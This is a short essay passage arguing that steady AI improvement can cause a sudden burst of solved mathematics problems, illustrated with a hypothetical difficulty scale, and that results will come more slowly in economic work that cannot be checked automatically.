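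A run of discoveries doesn't require a sudden improvement in AI either. In mathematics, for example, people have already solved most of the problems that are easy for them, so many of the open ones are just beyond their ability. Suppose that people have solved every problem with a difficulty below 100, that 200 open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 120, and that an AI starts at 85 and improves by 5 points a year. It solves no open problem for three years and then solves 50 a year. Real problems are not on a single scale of difficulty, but the example shows how steady progress in AI can produce an application burst. A rival AI three months behind would reach the first open problem when the leader had solved only about a dozen, so a burst doesn't require one team to be far ahead.

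Results are likely to come more slowly in most of the economy than in mathematics. A program can automatically check a proof written in a suitable formal language, just as it can score a game of Go, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas without waiting for a person or an experiment to judge them. Most work, such as testing drugs or redesigning factories, can't be checked this way.
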